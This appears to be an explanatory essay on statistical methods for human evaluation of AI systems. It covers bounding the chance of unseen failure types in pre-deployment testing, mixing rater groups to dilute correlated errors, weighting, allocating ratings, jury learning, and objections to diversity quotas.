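An evaluator can estimate how likely the next session is to produce a kind of failure she hasn't seen before, instead of counting the remaining flaws. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper limit on this probability by treating the test as a series of bets. In a simple version, the evaluator bets against the claim that the probability is still at least u. Her stake starts at 1. Each session multiplies it by 1 + u if no new kind of failure appears, and by u if one does. If the claim is true, the stake won't grow on average, so a stake of 20 is strong evidence against it. With u = 10%, the stake reaches 20 after 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure.

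The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so a burst of early failures doesn't spoil the whole test. The evaluator can check the limit after every session and stop when it is low enough, with at most a 5% chance that the limit was ever too low. She has to draw the tasks from real use or know exactly how her sample differs from it.

The guarantee also depends on somebody recognising the failures. An AI labeller that systematically misses one kind of failure would make the limit too low, so Li and colleagues require every true failure to have some chance of an audit that labels it correctly. In a test on records of coding agents, their cheapest version needed 896 correct labels on average, compared with 3,045 when every session got one, but it had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. These figures are for a limit of 10%, which would be far too high for a dangerous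 failure. The experiment also treated the labels of an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, as correct. In a real evaluation, the limit would cover only the kinds of failure that the auditors can recognise.

### Mixing groups of raters

If the raters in one group tend to make the same errors, recruiting from several groups can dilute those errors. Suppose the evaluator divides n places equally among g groups. The errors of two raters have a correlation of a if they belong to the same group and b if they don't. Each rater shares a group with n/g − 1 others and belongs to a different group from the remaining n − n/g. Putting these numbers into the earlier formula for the variance of an average gives

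Var(average) = s²[(1 − a)/n + b + (a − b)/g]

More raters shrink the first term and more groups shrink the last, but nothing shrinks b. The effective number of raters is s² divided by this variance. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, it is:

| Groups | 20 raters | 200 raters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 8.3 |

Twenty raters from four groups provide about as much information as 5.4 independent raters, while 200 from one group provide only about as much as 3.3. Adding more groups can't raise this equivalent number above 10 (1/b, where b is the correlation between the errors of raters from different groups).

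The formula applies to average scores, not to majority votes. It assumes that all raters have equally large errors, that a is the same in every group, and that b is the same for every pair of groups. It also assumes that errors average to zero across all the groups she might have recruited. If every group works from the same flawed policy, the formula leaves out the resulting bias, and mixing groups won't reduce it.

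Mixing groups helps more when the gap between a and b is wider, and the gap may be small for demographic groups. In D3CODE, the 21-country study of offensive comments, North American raters agreed with each other at 0.14 and with everyone else at 0.11. If these were the values of a and b, 20 raters from one group would be worth 5.5 independent raters, 20 from four groups would be worth 6.2, and 200 from one group would be worth 6.9, so the larger panel would beat the mixed one. These figures are only a rough guide, because they describe agreement between ratings rather than correlation between errors. Groups with different trainers or professions may have a wider gap. An evaluator could estimate the gap by running a pilot with planted replies before paying for a bigger panel.

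### Recruiting and weighting

In *stratified recruitment*, the evaluator decides in advance how many people to recruit from each group, instead of taking whoever signs up first. To find out whether drug advice is dangerous, she could reserve places for people who have prescribed, dispensed or taken the drugs. To learn what a population thinks, she needs groups whose opinions differ and whose shares of the population she knows.

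Equal numbers from each group make the groups easy to compare but may misrepresent the population. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population and half of a panel of 100, and 60% of its members call a reply unsafe, compared with 40% of everyone else. The panel's plain average is 50%. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%

Weighting reduces precision somewhat because it relies more heavily on some people's answers. Here the weighted panel is about as precise as 86 raters with equal weights. The loss is larger when a group is badly underrepresented. Only two of the 104 raters in the final DICES-350 panel were white millennials. If white millennials were 12% of the population, each of the two would count as about six raters, and one careless person could noticeably change the result. Weighting also can't represent a group with nobody on the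 panel.

When raters are judging a matter of fact, the evaluator could give more weight to those who do well on planted replies and whose errors differ from those of the other raters. Population weights are the wrong choice for such questions. Pharmacists, for example, are a tiny share of the population, but that shouldn't make their verdict on a drug combination count for less.

### More items or more raters per item?

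Findings on how to divide a fixed number of ratings among items seem to conflict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons between models could be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings on each.

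One reason for the difference is that the same person usually rates many items. Suppose raters' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the same five people judge every reply, their average strictness will typically be off by about 6.7 points, no matter how many replies they judge. With 100 people, it will typically be off by 1.5 points. An evaluator can have all 100 people rate every reply, or give each reply to a different handful of them. The second option is much cheaper if she only needs an overall rate.

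Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when an analysis ignores the fact that the same people rate many items. They simulated comparisons between a model that matched human raters and a slightly worse one, made by randomly altering 30% of the responses. When they compared the models' majority labels on DICES-350 using 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 if they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 if they kept the same people across conversations. In a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, keeping track of the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

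The best division also depends on what the evaluator compares. Pandita and colleagues needed 5,000 ratings, at 40 per conversation, to tell the models apart by majority label when they kept the same people across the DICES conversations. They needed only 1,000, at 100 per conversation, when they compared the full spread of ratings. For the social media comments, one rating per comment was enough to compare majority labels. But most of those comments originally had only about five raters, and the results looked similar when the team kept just five of the DICES raters. Extra ratings of the comments may have seemed useless because the data contained so few different people.

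A practical compromise is to collect a few ratings on most replies and many on a random subset, which shows how often a small panel misses a disagreement among raters. Concentrating the ratings on certain topics often gains little. Lee proves that if the difference between two models is spread evenly across types of prompt, no allocation does much better than giving each type judgements in proportion to its share of prompts. If the difference is concentrated in a few types, a small pilot can find them and the evaluator can spend the rest of her budget there. But if the pilot's raters know nothing about drug interactions, the pilot won't identify that topic, so she needs outside advice to choose it.

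### Deciding whose votes count

An overall violation rate can hide that one group of raters found far more problems than another. Evaluators can report each group's rate alongside it, with the group's size and a margin of error. If they run independent tests on ten groups at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one group will appear to differ when none does. An unexpected difference is therefore a reason to collect more ratings. Evaluators also need to keep individual verdicts with a permanent ID for each rater, which many public datasets leave out.

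Reporting by group leaves the final decision open. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a system that lets the evaluator choose whose ratings determine that decision. They trained it on toxicity ratings from 0 to 4, which Deepak Kumar and others had collected from 17,280 people, to predict how each person would rate a new comment. The evaluator specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system then draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and uses the median of these averages as the verdict.

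The system can also show how much a verdict depends on the jury's composition. Suppose six jurors come from a group with an average predicted score of 0.8 and six from a group with an average of 1.3. The jury's score is 1.05, above the threshold of 1 for calling a comment toxic. Moving two seats from the second group to the first lowers the score to 0.97 and reverses the verdict. The system searches for the smallest change in composition that reverses the verdict, so the evaluator can see which verdicts depend on a few seats.

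Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that people disagreed about. Not all of these reversals are due to the juries' make-up, since the standard classifier also used a different method. A fairer test would use the same system to compare the moderators' juries with one that mirrors the original dataset. The experiment also can't show that the new decisions were better, only that they were closer to the predicted views of the people the moderators had chosen.

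Taking the median of many juries protects against poor predictions about a few jurors, but Gordon and colleagues note that it protects less against errors that affect most of them. The jurors also have to come from the existing pool. If none of the 17,280 people in it knew about lithium, no jury could include someone who did.

### Objections to diversity requirements

Whether it is worth paying for separate contractors, translators and trainers for several groups depends on the gap between a and b. In the first example above, 20 raters from four groups would be better than 200 from one group, and would cost half as much even at five times the price per person. In the second example, the larger panel would be better, so requiring four groups would waste money. For a harm that very few people understand, hiring one specialist to audit a sample may do more good than diversifying the whole panel.

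Some people also worry that quotas will replace good raters with worse ones, which can happen. For example, a panel of 20 raters from one group, with a = 0.3, is worth 3.0 independent raters. If ten of them are replaced with people from another group whose errors are typically twice as large, and b = 0.1, the panel is worth only 1.8 independent raters of the original quality. Reducing the new group's share of the weight to about an eighth raises this to 2.9, which is still slightly below the original panel. An evaluator can avoid this trade-off by letting the experts decide and allowing everyone else to send a reply back for review. The newcomers can then point out a danger the experts have missed, and their mistakes only add some reviewing time.

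Another objection is that a quota makes one person the spokesman for a whole group. The results of jury learning support this concern. Without any information about the rater, the model's predictions were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding the rater's demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding the rater's individual identity reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came from the individual's ratings of other comments. An evaluator should recruit several people from each group and report how much they disagree. If she can recruit only one, she can still use that person's observations, but she shouldn't present them as the group's view.

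Matching raters to content about their own group also exposes them to more abuse. Suppose ten of 100 raters belong to a targeted group, and 1,000 abusive replies about that group need five ratings each. If the evaluator assigns raters at random, each person reads about 50 replies. If only group members rate them, each member reads 500. If each panel of five includes two members, each member reads 200. The toxicity classifier trained on mixed panels' labels was almost as accurate as the one trained on group members' labels alone, so group members may not need to do all the rating. Raters should also be able to skip items without losing pay, although the evaluator then has to check whether those who skip most are the ones who would have objected to the replies.

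To group raters, the evaluator has to ask them about themselves, sometimes about sensitive matters such as sexual orientation. Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could combine such data with other records to identify individuals. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can limit the questions to traits that matter for the test, store the answers separately from names, and publish no results for very small groups. Withholding those results conflicts with reporting by group, because the people with the rarest knowledge are often in the smallest groups. The evaluator could give those results to an outside auditor instead.

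Finally, the person who chooses the groups may have blind spots too. The 18 moderators in the jury experiment were all under 35, and 12 were white. They could allocate seats only by gender, race and political affiliation, so they could not reserve one for a pharmacist, for example. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a developer could deliberately exclude a group, or use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and giving affected people a way to challenge it. The developer should also commit to the composition before seeing the results, so that it can't try different juries until one passes the system.
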